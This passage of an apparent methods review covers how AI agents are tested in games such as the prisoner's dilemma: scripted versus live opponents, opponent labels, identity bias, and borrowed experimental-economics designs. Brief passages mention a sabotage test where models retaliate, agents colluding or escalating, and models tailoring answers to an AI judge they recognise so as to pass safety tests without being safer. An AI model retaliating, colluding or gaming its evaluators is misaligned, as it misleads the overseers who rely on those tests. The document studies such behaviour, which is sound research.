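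More generally, suppose the agent's rate changes by *b* points for each point of change in its partner's rate, and the partner's rate changes by *c* points for each point of change in the agent's. An effect of *d* points against a recording then becomes *d*/(1 − *bc*) against a live partner. If both agents return cooperation, *b* and *c* are positive and live play amplifies the effect. If the partner instead exploits cooperators, *c* is negative and the effect shrinks. With *b* = 0.7 and *c* = −0.5, 5 points become 3.7.

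Scripted opponents work well for testing one agent's dispositions, such as whether a new model retaliates when attacked. Every model faces the same provocation, and testers can include kinds that live agents rarely produce. In Anthropic's sabotage test, each model faced copies of itself. A scripted saboteur would have shown which model strikes back more without that complication. Economists use computer players in experiments on people for similar reasons. Scripts also stay the same, so testers can compare models released years apart.

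Testing whether agents will collude or escalate when they work side by side requires live opponents, which should run on the models that the agent will meet. The results may change when those models change. Live opponents are also hard to avoid in open conversation, because prewritten replies stop making sense once the agent writes something unexpected, so researchers often script only the opening messages.

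### Changes that other players can respond to

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) draws a related distinction for causal games, which are diagrams of cause and effect in which some variables are players' decisions. Each player has a policy, a rule that determines its decision in every situation it might face. Post-policy interventions come after the players have settled on their policies, while pre-policy interventions come before and so can also affect which policies the players choose. Suppose a regulator doubles the fine for price-fixing. Sellers who have already committed to their pricing rules will only pay more if they are caught colluding, but sellers who learn of the change before committing may decide not to collude.

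An opponent can react to moves without changing its policy. Tit for Tat, for example, reacts in every round but always follows the same rule. A live AI opponent that sees only moves also follows the same policy whatever persona the other agent has, although it may end up in different situations. Its policy changes if the tester tells it about the other agent's persona, or if its owner rewrites its instructions in response. Most live experiments on AI agents therefore measure post-policy effects. They don't show what would happen once the opposing agents' owners had time to adapt, which matters a great deal for an exploit like the one that won so much value in the negotiation competition.

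*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to cases where each player knows about only some of the interventions. A tester could apply this by changing one agent's persona in every run and telling its live opponent about the change in half of them. The difference in results between the two halves is the effect of telling the opponent.

### The same persona as prose, a list and a table

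Ye and colleagues made the fullest comparison of scripted and live opponents. They ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with four models and 30 runs per condition. The persona told agents to maximise their long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play. Only the persona's format changed, from a short prose paragraph to a bullet list or a two-column table. In the scripted games, the agent played separately against Tit for Tat, a player that chose at random, one that always cooperated and one that always defected. In the live games, it played a copy of itself with the same persona in the same format.

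When GPT-5.2 played a live copy, it cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose persona and 23.0% with the list. To compare this with the scripted games, Ye and colleagues define a gap,

A = S_live − S_scripted.

S_live is the size of the change in cooperation with a live copy, ignoring its direction. S_scripted is the average size of the change against the four scripts. For GPT-5.2, A = 0.752 − 0.271 = 0.481. A positive A means that the format mattered more in live play. In percentage points, the results were:

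| Model | Prose to list: scripted | Live | A | Prose to table: scripted | Live | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | +48.1 | 58.9 | 1.2 | −57.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | +46.2 | 42.9 | 14.3 | −28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | +28.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 | +28.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | −8.7 | 5.5 | 7.7 | +2.2 |

All of these gaps except the last are statistically distinguishable from zero. For GPT-5.2 and Claude, live play amplified the effect of switching from prose to a list but dampened the effect of switching from prose to a table, so amplification depends on more than the model. In the paper's 48 such comparisons, which include changes to the description of the game and the format of the agent's memory, live play amplified the effect in 9, dampened it in 15 and made no detectable difference in 24.

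The three versions of the persona differ slightly in wording as well as layout. The list and the table both give "stay strategic and competitive" its own line, while the prose mentions staying competitive only at the end of a sentence. That difference could explain why Gemini cooperated about 36 points less with the list or the table than with the prose. But it can't explain why GPT-5.2 cooperated about 97% of the time with the table and 23% with the list, since those two versions share nearly all their wording.

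### What the gap mixes together

A combines the effect of feedback between the agents with the effect of the opponent's own change, because the live games changed the format of both players' personas, while the scripted games changed only one player's. In the toy example, feedback added 4.8 points to the direct effect of 5, and the opponent's change added another 6.9.

A mixed pair would separate them. The tester would start with two agents that both have the prose persona, and record their moves. Three further conditions would then add one element at a time:

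1. An agent with the list persona plays against the recording, which gives the direct effect.
2. The same agent plays a live opponent with the prose persona, which adds feedback.
3. Both agents have the list persona, which adds the opponent's own change.

A also depends on which scripts are used. In the toy example, the new persona adds 5 points against each of the three scripts that ignore the agent's moves and 16.7 against Tit for Tat, an average of 7.9. The effect in live play, with both personas changed, is 16.7, so A is 8.8 points even though the effect is no larger in live play than against Tit for Tat. Much of the amplification reported for GPT-5.2 could arise this way. Its four scripted effects sum to about 108 points, so the effect against Tit for Tat could have been as large as the 75 points seen in live play. Comparing the live result with each script separately would show whether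 it was.

GPT-5.2's results for the table raise a different problem, because the reported average difference from prose, 58.9 points, seems too large given how the model played against a live copy. It cooperated with the copy in about 97% of moves or more in both formats, so it mostly saw a record of unbroken mutual cooperation. A cooperating agent sees the same record against Tit for Tat and against the player that always cooperates, so the format should make little difference against those scripts either. Even a 100-point difference against each of the other two scripts would bring the average to only about 50 points.

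The scripted and live games therefore probably differed in something besides the opponent's moves. One possible difference is the name given to the other player. In the experiments on memory format, that name is "Opponent" in the record of scripted games and "Other agent" in the record of live ones. If the persona experiments did the same, A also includes the effect of that label. If the prompts were identical, an agent should be equally cooperative in the first round of scripted and live games, which anyone can check in the data that Ye and colleagues released.

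### Separating behaviour from label

An opponent can influence an agent through what it does and through what the agent believes it to be. Honest labels confound the two, because the label changes whenever the opponent does. To separate them, a tester can cross the opponent's true identity with the label it carries. In this invented example, the figures are an agent's cooperation rate:

| | Labelled "model X" | Labelled "model Y" |
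|---|---|---|
| **Really model X** | 80% | 70% |
| **Really model Y** | 60% | 50% |

A tester who used only honest labels would find a 30-point difference, from 80% to 50%. The full table shows that 20 of those points come from the opponent's behaviour and 10 from its label.

A simpler method is to fix the opponent's words and change only the label describing the opponent. *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) did this with prewritten arguments. In one task, an agent with no persona was given the race or gender of a supposed author and read that author's argument against its position on a social or political claim. GPT-4o changed its position 66.4% of the time when the author was described as White and 78.7% when the author was described as Asian. Across three models, two tasks and both kinds of label, the gap between the most and least persuasive label averaged 6.7 points.

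Some of that average is chance, because the highest of four or five noisy estimates always exceeds the lowest. In the persuasion task, with about 1,700 trials per label, chance alone would typically produce a gap of two or three points, so a gap of 12 points is clearly real. GPT-4o's gap of 1.3 points between genders on science questions may be due to chance.

In Li and colleagues' persuasion task, labelling an author White lowered persuasion by 1.5 to 3.7 points relative to an unlabelled author, depending on the model, while labelling the author Black raised it by 6.7 to 9.6. Most of the gap between the two labels came from greater deference to Black authors, so the paper's conclusion that models distrust advantaged groups may not be the best description of the result.

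### Favouring one's own kind

Li and colleagues also gave both agents personas and tested every pairing. Agents with matching personas agreed more often than the average pair in 11 of 12 comparisons. The excess averaged 6.3 points in the persuasion task but only 1.3 on science questions. This excess is an effect of the pairing, because each persona appears equally often in each position, which cancels out any general tendency of a persona to persuade or give in.

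Longer conversations are harder to interpret. After five rounds with GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, Black agents had persuaded White agents nearly 10 percentage points more often than the reverse. But by then each agent's persona was influencing the new arguments it wrote, so the wording varied along with the racial label.

*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied similarity instead of race or gender. Agents first answered a multiple-choice question alone, and the analysis kept only those that answered correctly. Each agent then saw a wrong answer from a peer whose persona was either similar or dissimilar to its own. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, GPT-4o adopted a similar peer's wrong answer 38.3% of the time and a dissimilar peer's 30.8% of the time. Across three models and six question sets, agents adopted the similar peer's answer more often in all 18 comparisons,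 by an average of 5 percentage points. The peer's similarity mattered much less than the wrong answer itself, which often misled agents whichever peer gave it.

When a similar and a dissimilar peer gave different wrong answers at the same time, the gap for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro rose to 20.8 points for the most sharply contrasting personas. The agent had to weigh one peer against the other, so this larger figure does not measure how much a lone peer would influence it.

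The peer's apparent expertise may partly explain the result. In the paper's sample prompt, the agent is a software engineer, the similar peer is a data scientist and the dissimilar peer is an artist. On a technical question, anyone might reasonably trust the data scientist more. A better test would also show the same two peers to an agent cast as an artist. If that agent also preferred the data scientist, the cause would be apparent expertise, and if it preferred the fellow artist, the cause would be similarity.

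Lei and colleagues also report that the bias nearly vanished when they hid the peers' personas, and treat this as evidence that identity caused it. But with the personas hidden, the agent saw only two anonymous wrong answers in random order and could not tell which peer was similar to it. The measured bias had to be near zero, so the result only confirms that the procedure worked. Their comparison of identical answers from different peers is much better evidence that identity caused the bias.

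### Telling a model that it is playing itself

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) studied labels that name the opponent's model. In its public goods game, two players each receive 10 points a round for 20 rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally, so each contributed point returns 0.8 to each player. The contributor loses 0.2 points, but the pair gains 0.6 overall.

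GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. In half of the games, the prompt described the opponent as another AI agent. In the other half, it falsely gave the opponent the player's own model name. The players also received instructions to be selfish, to serve the collective good, or neither. A second study reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked for reasoning. This table shows how many more points models contributed when told that they were playing themselves:

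| Model | Both neutral: study 1 | Study 2 | Both selfish: study 1 | Study 2 | Both collective: study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.5 | +0.3 | +3.0 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +3.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.2 | −0.2 | +2.0 | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | +0.1 | −0.4 | +2.6 | −0.6 | −2.8 | −0.1 |

Long and Teplica conclude that the effect survived the rewording in a slightly weaker form, but the table shows a much larger drop. With selfish instructions, the average effect fell from 2.7 points to about −0.1, and the effect reversed in two of the four models. The repeated reminders may have caused much of the original effect. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 complained about a seventh reminder and took it as growing emphasis on competition.

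The prompts also differed in more than the name. In the first study, the selfish or collective instruction came before the game description when the opponent was anonymous and after it when the opponent was named. Only the neutral prompts seem to have differed in the name alone, and with those the effect was half a point or less. In the second study, the anonymous prompt described a game "against another AI" and mentioned "your opponent", while the named prompt described a game "with" the named model. That difference in tone could affect cooperation by itself.

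Feedback may have enlarged some of these differences, since both players were live and both received the label. It cannot explain all of them, because most models in the first study already differed by two or three points in the opening round. But the design has no condition that names a different model, so it can't distinguish the effect of self-recognition from the effect of naming any specific opponent.

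In a third study, four copies of one model played together, so the label was true. Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told that the others were copies. In the second study, where the label was false, it had slightly lowered the model's contributions. This difference may not be due to whether the label was true, because the third study also had four players instead of two, which halved each player's return on a contributed point.

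### Adapting to a known partner

A label can also be useful information. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025), one model wrote guidance that another used to solve mathematics problems. Telling the first model which model would use its guidance raised the accuracy of weaker solvers by up to 10%, apparently because the guidance became more structured. It made little difference to stronger solvers.

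In another test, models answered each question twice, once knowing which model would judge the answer and once without knowing. The judge then picked the better answer. The informed answer won more often in 19 of 25 combinations of writer and judge. Claude's informed answers beat its uninformed ones by about two to one or more with nearly every judge, while DeepSeek usually did no better, or worse, when it knew the judge. Choi and colleagues treat the overall result as evidence that models tailor answers to the judge's tastes. Such tailoring would matter for safety tests that use AI judges, because a model could please a judge it recognised without being any safer. But naming any judge might prompt more careful answers. Researchers could check by giving writers the wrong judge's name, which should remove the advantage if it comes from tailoring but not if it comes from extra care.

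Knowing the target's name had no clear effect on how often models persuaded other models to produce prohibited content. The success rate with the name ranged from 0.75 to 1.16 times the rate without it.

### Why hiding names may not hide identity

Removing the labels eliminates label effects only if the agent cannot identify the opponent from the opponent's writing. Choi and colleagues tested whether models can make such identifications by showing them a single output and asking which of five model families had produced it. Models were best at identifying their own family, often with over 90% accuracy, and some could also identify GPT.

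A model's high accuracy on its own family is weak evidence of recognition, because a model that always guessed its own family would get 100%. The paper's main measure, the F1 score, partly corrects for this by penalising wrong guesses. But the larger families each had two of the nine models tested, so a model from one of them that always guessed its own family would still score about 0.36 if all nine contributed equally. GPT, Claude and Llama models scored 0.33 to 0.37 on their own families in the three tasks charted in the paper's main text. Much of the apparent self-recognition could therefore come from a tendency to guess their own family.

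The evidence that familiarity matters is better. Models identified the source of 33.8% of outputs when the source model was released before their training data ended, and 14.9% when it was newer. Picking at random among the six options, one of which was "cannot identify", would give about 17%, so on this evidence the models could not recognise newer models from a single output.

Even so, a model's text can reveal its identity. On the simulated social network, a simple classifier could usually tell the models apart. An agent can also respond to a model's style without identifying the model. If it trusts long, confident messages, it will trust a model that writes them. Over many rounds, even a game with only two moves may reveal something about who is playing.

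Model names can also reach an agent by several routes. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) studied a system in which three agents score political statements, read one another's scores and reasoning, and then revise. The study measured how far the agents moved towards the others' average. Hiding the model names in the exchanged scores changed this by less than 0.02 points on a scale from −2 to +2. Also hiding the fact-checking model's name produced differences of 0.03 to 0.09. Names increased movement towards the others when all three agents ran on the same model and reduced it when they ran on different models.

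Dietrich concludes that hiding names in only one place can conceal a real bias, because effects from different places cancel out. The advice to hide every name is sensible, but the data hardly support the finding behind it. None of the effects was statistically significant. The experiment also ran the same condition twice, with all names visible, and the two results differed by 0.01 to 0.06. For two of the four groups of agents, that difference was larger than the supposed effect of the names. Even with every name hidden, the agents moved towards one another by 0.2 to 0.6 points, so what their peers had written influenced them far more than the names did.

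A tester could also hide style by having a separate model rewrite every message in a common voice, and then check whether a classifier can still tell the authors apart. If it can't, any remaining difference in how agents treat two opponents must come from the content of the messages or the moves. The rewriting might remove part of what makes one model persuasive, so the tester should compare the results with runs that use the original messages.

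## Methods from experimental economics and how far they carry over

Economists have long run games in the laboratory, and they too had to work out what caused a player's choices. Many of their methods deal with difficulties that arise because the players are people, who get bored, remember the previous task and care what the experimenter thinks of them. Experiments with AI agents avoid some of these difficulties but introduce others.

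### Paying people so that they want something known

A researcher who studies a market needs to know what the good is worth to each buyer, which is hard to observe with real goods. In papers from 1976 and 1982, the economist Vernon Smith dealt with this by setting the value himself, a method called induced value. Suppose a subject can buy a token and redeem it with the experimenter for $5. The token has no other use, so she should buy it at any price below $5, whatever her tastes. Smith noted that she must have a right to the $5, because otherwise she has no motive to buy.

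Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides, lists Smith's conditions for this to work:

- Subjects always prefer more money to less.
- Their pay depends on what they do, and they understand how. (A fixed fee for turning up doesn't count.)
- The pay outweighs effort, boredom and any other private cost.
- Each subject sees only their own payoff, so nobody plays to help or beat the others.

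An AI agent playing for 3 points isn't paid. Its network doesn't change during the test, so the points exist only as text in its prompt. In place of payment, the experimenter relies on an instruction such as "maximise your total" and on whatever the model learned in training about numbers called points, penalties or dollars. Neither is as dependable as cash is with human subjects. An added instruction may have decided whether the agents in Manoranjan and Gaikwad's climate game followed their payoffs, and changing the units altered cooperation in Han and colleagues' experiment.

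To check whether an agent has adopted the goal of maximising its own points, a tester can remove the other player and offer a choice between 3 points and 5. Suppose the agent takes the 5 in 98% of runs but cooperates in 70% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas. It acts on points when nothing else is at stake, so its cooperation needs an explanation other than indifference to points. If it takes the 5 in only 60% of runs, its moves in the game are weak evidence of how it treats other players. The experiment should also vary the goal instruction, because "maximise your own points", "maximise the group's points" and no goal at all may produce three different results.

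The condition that participants see only their own payoffs carries over poorly to evaluations of AI agents. Smith was studying markets and wanted to keep altruism and rivalry out, but people who test AI agents for cooperation or sabotage usually want to observe them.

### Games against computers

When people cooperate at a cost to themselves, they may be kind or they may have misunderstood the game. Houser and Kurzban, in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), separated the two by having some people play with computer players. Groups of four played a public goods game for ten rounds, and each player had 50 tokens a round. A token kept was worth one cent to its owner, and a token contributed was worth half a cent to each of the four players. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver a net half cent and earned the group two cents in total.

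Twenty subjects played in groups of people. Another 32 each played with three computers, which together contributed three quarters of the average total for a human group in the same round. These 32 subjects knew that their partners were computers, and they saw how much the computers would give before deciding on their own contributions. Since those contributions could not help any other person, Houser and Kurzban attributed all of them to confusion.

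| Share of tokens contributed | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With people** | 62% | 51% | 52.8% |
| **With computers** | 46% | 14% | 28.6% |
| **Difference** | 16 points | 37 points | 24.2 points |

By this measure, confusion accounts for 54% (28.6/52.8) of what people gave. Contributions fell by 32 points with computers but only 11 with people, so Houser and Kurzban concluded that fading confusion could explain the whole decline.

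The same subtraction implies that kindness more than doubled during the game, from 16 points to 37. This odd result probably arose because people understood the game sooner when they played with computers. Each round with computers began with a reminder that the computers' contributions were already fixed, a hint that people in human groups did not get. Houser and Kurzban accept that people in the computer groups may have been less confused. If so, 54% is too low, and the explanation of the decline is less secure. *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber, 2008) is a comment on the earlier paper. Its experiment instead kept people confused by withholding information they needed to understand the game. Learning while confused explained 41% of the change in contributions over time, which Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber treat as a lower bound.

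Experiments with computer players also cast doubt on a popular way of sorting people into types. Many subjects are "conditional cooperators", who give more when others give more, and researchers usually interpret this as fairness. But according to *Data from: Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), people fall into the same types when they play with computers, where matching contributions can't be a matter of fairness.

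Comparing a live partner with a script doesn't isolate an AI agent's concern for its partner's payoff, because a live AI partner gets no more use out of its points than a script does. Only the description of the partner changes. A tester could keep the other contributions identical and describe them as coming from people who will be paid, from AI agents or from a fixed list of numbers. If the agent contributes 60% of its tokens when told about paid people and 55% when told about a list of numbers, at most 5 percentage points depend on who is supposed to benefit.

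The other 55 points don't necessarily come from confusion. The tester can ask the agent what it would earn by giving nothing and by giving everything. If it answers correctly and still gives half its tokens to a list of numbers, it hasn't made an arithmetic error, but it may be repeating what players do in the many written accounts of this game.

In 1995 the economist James Andreoni used a different method, in which all the players are live. He paid people from a fixed pool according to their rank, with the lowest contributor earning the most, so cooperation could not raise the group's total earnings. Andreoni and Croson (2008), in *Partners versus Strangers*, report that confusion accounted for at least a third of the cooperation in that study, and a taste for cooperating accounted for at least 43%. A tester could give AI agents the same scoring rule, but it is harder to explain than the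 ordinary one and may cause some of the confusion it is supposed to measure.

### A reply to every possible move

Ordinary play produces little data about rare situations. In one experiment, 66 first movers could either take a fixed payment or pass the decision to a second player, and only five passed it. The researchers had asked all 66 second players in advance what they would do if the decision came to them, so they collected 66 responses instead of five. This is the strategy method, a simplified form of a procedure that Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. Each subject states a response to every move the other player might make, and the experimenters carry out the response to the actual move.

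People might answer the strategy method's hypothetical questions more calmly than they would react to a real insult. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) reviews 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results. Some of the studies were small enough to miss a real difference. In one that Brandts and Charness class as mixed, 8 of 19 people cooperated in direct play and 5 of 19 did with the strategy method. That 16-point gap could easily be due to chance.

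Punishment is the clearest exception. All five relevant studies found more punishment or rejection in direct play, a result that would have only a 1 in 32 chance of occurring if the method made no difference. In their own earlier experiment, Brandts and Charness let people pay to punish a partner who had acted against them after sending either a deceptive or an honest message.

| Share who punished | After deception | After honesty | Effect of deception |
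|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy method** | 28% | 12% | 16 points |
| **Direct play** | 56% | 27% | 29 points |

Deception provokes punishment under both methods, but about half as much under the strategy method as in direct play. Brandts and Charness know of no case in which an effect found with the strategy method did not appear in direct play, though at least one effect appeared only in direct play. The strategy method therefore seems more likely to understate an effect than to produce a false one.

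With an AI agent, a tester can see responses to many different histories, as in the strategy method, without asking hypothetical questions. The tester writes a history of earlier moves into the prompt, asks for the next move, then resets the agent and repeats this with another history. To the agent, each history looks like something that has just happened. Doing this to people would mean lying to them about what the other player did, which experimental economists forbid.

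Fixed histories would help interpret the "strategic fingerprints" in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. GPT-4o-mini forgave more defections when it faced mostly AI models, but those opponents also led it into different situations. Giving it the same histories with each kind of opponent would show whether its response had changed. Giving several models the same histories would also make their fingerprints comparable.

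One round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, so there are 64 possible histories after three rounds and 262,144 after nine. Most would never occur in play. A made-up history may also contain moves the agent would not have made, such as a betrayal by an agent that never betrays, and the agent might then continue that behavior simply because it appears in the record. It is safer to take histories from the agent's own recorded games, including any reasoning it wrote down, and change only the opponent's last move.

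### Partners, strangers and perfect strangers

People need a few rounds to learn a game, but if they keep the same partners, they can also build a reputation. Economists separate learning from reputation by controlling who meets whom. In a "partners" design, groups stay together for the whole game. In a "strangers" design, people are randomly regrouped each round and may meet again without knowing it. In a "perfect strangers" design, no two people meet twice.

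*Why Free Ride?* (Andreoni, 1988) is the best-known comparison of partners, who stay in the same group every round, with strangers, who are regrouped each round. Subjects played a ten-round public goods game in groups of five, with 50 tokens each per round. If people contribute to encourage others to give later, partners should contribute more than strangers. Instead, partners contributed less in every round, averaging 16.6 tokens against the strangers' 20.7. In the last round, when contributions could no longer influence later giving, partners gave 5.8 tokens and strangers 12.2.

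In half of the sessions, Andreoni then announced an unexpected new set of rounds. The partners' contributions returned to within 0.2 tokens of their starting level. The strangers' contributions rose from 9.9 to 14.5 but had fallen to 5.3 two rounds later. This result is hard to reconcile with Houser and Kurzban's explanation of the decline, because people who had understood the game by round 10 should still have understood it in round 11.

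Later studies disagree on whether partners or strangers give more. Andreoni and Croson count four results in which strangers gave more, five in which partners did and four with no difference. The closest replication found the opposite of Andreoni's result for the first ten rounds, although the restart again had a larger effect on partners. The best explanation Andreoni and Croson offer is that strangers behave less predictably, which would make results vary between studies.

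Random regrouping also often puts the same people together again. When 20 people are divided into groups of five, a player has about a 65% chance of meeting at least one member of their last group in the next round. Even perfect strangers, who never meet more than once, can influence each other indirectly if A changes B's behaviour, B then meets C, and C later meets A. A stricter arrangement, called a turnpike, prevents this by seating players in two facing rows and moving one row along by a seat each round. Twenty people can play ten rounds this way.

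With AI agents, a tester can supply a new opponent for every round, however many rounds there are. The agent remembers earlier rounds, but each opponent starts with an empty memory, so the agent's earlier actions can't affect how the next opponent treats it. Shared records such as message boards must also start empty. The tester can also separate the effect of being remembered from the effect of expecting to be, which always go together for people. To do this, the tester has the agent play the same opponent throughout while the agent's prompt says the opponent is new each round, or the reverse.

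Agents can also carry over what they learn about opponents from one round to the next, even when each opponent is new. If all the opponents run on one model with one persona, an agent learns nearly as much about what to expect in the eleventh round from playing ten of them once each as from playing a single partner ten times. Human strangers differ more from one another. The tester would have to draw opponents from a varied pool to keep an agent from learning what to expect.

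### Why people in one session are not unrelated

Andreoni tested the difference between partners and strangers by treating all 700 contributions as independent draws. They were not independent, because they came from 70 people in six fixed groups of partners and two rooms of strangers, and players in a group respond to one another. The test therefore overstated the strength of the evidence, which may partly explain why later studies disagreed.

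Fréchette (2011), in *Session-effects in the laboratory*, uses the term "session effect" to mean that people in the same session behave more alike than people in different sessions, even after the analysis accounts for everything known to matter. Static session effects come from something that stays constant during the session, such as the person running it, while dynamic ones come from what happens during the session.

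A dynamic effect appeared in a coordination game where players chose a number from 1 to 7 and were paid according to their own choice and the group's median. If everyone chose the same number, no one could gain by switching. In all 12 sessions, the first-round median remained the median for all ten rounds, and in 11 everyone was choosing it by the end. The sessions settled on different numbers, so a researcher who ran one session per treatment would have found a large "treatment effect" that came from chance differences in the first round.

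Splitting a session into smaller groups to get more independent results can change the results themselves. Fréchette simulated players who choose option B only if they expect more than 60% of others to choose it, judging by the people they have met. In a very large population, players eventually stop choosing B. In sessions of 16 players, B still made up 2% of choices in the tenth round. When the same sessions were split into groups of four, B made up 17%, because a few early meetings have more influence in a small group.

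In evaluations of AI agents, the counterpart of a session is a run. The Grok agents' cycles of revenge in Emergence World were a dynamic effect, and in a second run of the same town they might have started with a different punch. Runs are much cheaper to repeat than sessions with people, so testers have less excuse for reporting only one.

Static effects are easier to overlook because they can affect every run in a condition. For example, a tester may run one condition on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and the provider may update the model in between. Alternating the conditions guards against this, but not against a quirk in the wording that all the runs share. The tester can detect such a quirk only by trying several wordings. Fréchette had trouble coming up with convincing examples of large static effects in human experiments. AI experiments may be more prone to them, since most of an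 agent's information about its situation often comes from the same few sentences of instructions.

### Changing one thing at a time

A treatment comparison is easiest to interpret if the conditions differ in only one respect. Economists often unintentionally introduce a second difference when each person goes through several conditions, because the conditions then also differ in their place in the sequence. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2005), Holt and Laury describe how this happened in their earlier study. They had offered people choices between safer and riskier lotteries, first for small sums, then for large hypothetical sums and last for large real ones. People took fewer risks when the large sums were real, and Holt and Laury concluded that high stakes make people more cautious.

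But most subjects faced the large real stakes only after the other tasks. Harrison and colleagues pointed this out and found that making the low-stakes choices first magnified the effect of raising the stakes. Holt and Laury agreed that their design had confounded order with treatment, and ran a new experiment in which some subjects saw only one payment condition.

The usual remedy is to give half the subjects the conditions in the opposite order, which works only if each condition affects the next one equally. Suppose people cooperate 50% of the time under rule A and 60% under rule B when they are new to the game, so the true effect of B is 10 points:

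| | Measured effect, A then B | Measured effect, B then A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Either rule adds 6 points to what follows** | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| **Only rule A adds 6 points to what follows** | 16 | 10 | 13 |

In the second row, reversing the order for half the subjects still leaves an error of 3 points.

Wiping an AI agent's memory between conditions eliminates carry-over from one condition to the next. The tester can run the same agent under rule A and rule B from the same starting state, which gives a like-for-like comparison without carry-over that no experiment on people can offer. This advantage is lost if the tester saves money by putting several conditions into one conversation, or if files from one run are still there in the next. Wiping the memory also doesn't remove order effects within a prompt. If "cooperate" always comes before "defect" in the list of options, some of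 the cooperation may be a preference for whichever option comes first, so the tester should shuffle the list.

### Copies are not a sample of people

An economist who recruits 50 students learns something about how students vary, whereas 50 runs of one agent show only how much one model's output varies given the same prompt. More runs make that estimate more precise but provide no information about other models, so a claim about "AI agents" needs a sample of models.

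This difference can reverse a result. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A benchmark released in August 2026 repeated the classic experiment with copies of a language model as the participants. Each copy stated a preference and estimated what percentage of the others shared it. The copies agreed with one another far more than people do, but their estimates stayed close to the modest majorities typical of humans. They therefore seemed to underestimate agreement, by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points. The reversal came from using a population of near-identical copies, not from an unusual tendency in the model to give low estimates.

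Giving each copy a different persona adds variety, but the tester then decides how much. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reruns published human experiments trial by trial on AI agents. Liu, Shang and colleagues treat each simulated participant as a combination of a base model and a specification, such as the participant's attributes, and they point out that earlier evaluations often mixed up the two.

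A strong persona can also fix an agent's behaviour so firmly that the treatment can't change it. In another of the August benchmark's experiments, a scripted peer either did the agent a favour or didn't, then asked for one that would leave the agent worse off. Whether or not the peer had done it a favour, an agent described as warm and cooperative always agreed and one described as sceptical and independent-minded almost never did, so the experiment couldn't measure reciprocity with either persona.

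Refusals also make conditions harder to compare. In one version of the benchmark's task of dividing points between members of two groups, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 23.8% of the time without a persona and about 2% of the time with either persona. Any comparison of favouritism between those conditions is therefore based on different selections of answers.

### When the model knows the experiment

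Language models are trained on text that describes the prisoner's dilemma and most other famous experiments, including how people behaved in them. A model that produces the human result may have the same tendency as people, or it may be reproducing what was in its training data. The August benchmark tried to distinguish these explanations by crossing two factors: whether the prompt named the psychological effect under study or presented the task as routine, and whether the task was the textbook version or a disguised one with invented content.

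The conformity task follows Solomon Asch's experiments, in which about a third of people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given it. Here, five scripted peers gave the wrong answer. These are the results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona:

| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Disguised, unnamed | Disguised, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
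| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
| Framing (gap between gain and loss wording) | 50 points | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 |
| Anchoring (0 = ignores a suggested number, 1 = adopts it) | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost (effect of money already spent) | 35 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named the experiment. In those cases, it often gave the right answer in its explanation and then overrode it to follow the group. Two Llama models hardly conformed in any of the four conditions. A researcher who had tested only gpt-oss-120B with the experiment named could have reported that language models are more conformist than people.

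Telling an agent that it is taking part in a study of conformity may simply work as a hint to conform, so this result is not quite evidence that the model recognised the experiment. The textbook version, which did not name the experiment, is the better test of unprompted recognition, and the model showed no sign of playing the expected role in it. Newer models might identify an experiment without being given its name.

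Disguising the conformity task gives clearer evidence of memorised behaviour. With the experiment named and an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of trials with Asch's lines and 4% with strings of invented symbols. We would expect this if the model was recalling the original experiment, but the Llama models also made more mistakes on the symbols when no peers were present, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The framing effect instead grew with the disguise, so gpt-oss-120B was not just repeating a remembered figure. It could still have learned that such experiments generally produce a gap. The benchmark used only one scenario for each version of the framing task, so the difference could also come from the scenarios.

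Disguising a textbook experiment can change more than its familiarity, as happened with anchoring. The textbook questions were about real quantities that the model could recall, and it ignored the suggested number. The disguised version used invented quantities, so the suggested number was the only information available and it was reasonable to use it. A fairer disguise would have used real but obscure quantities that the model could estimate only roughly.

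Games are easier to disguise because their payoffs can stay the same. A tester could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a dispute between two beekeepers over shared meadows, give the two moves neutral labels, and run that story with and without the game's name. A test with a wrong name would also be useful, and the August benchmark does not yet include one. In a stag hunt, another standard game, a player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates. If an agent cooperates more when the prompt calls a prisoner's dilemma a stag hunt, it is responding to the name rather than the payoffs.

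## Telling imitation apart from a shared cause

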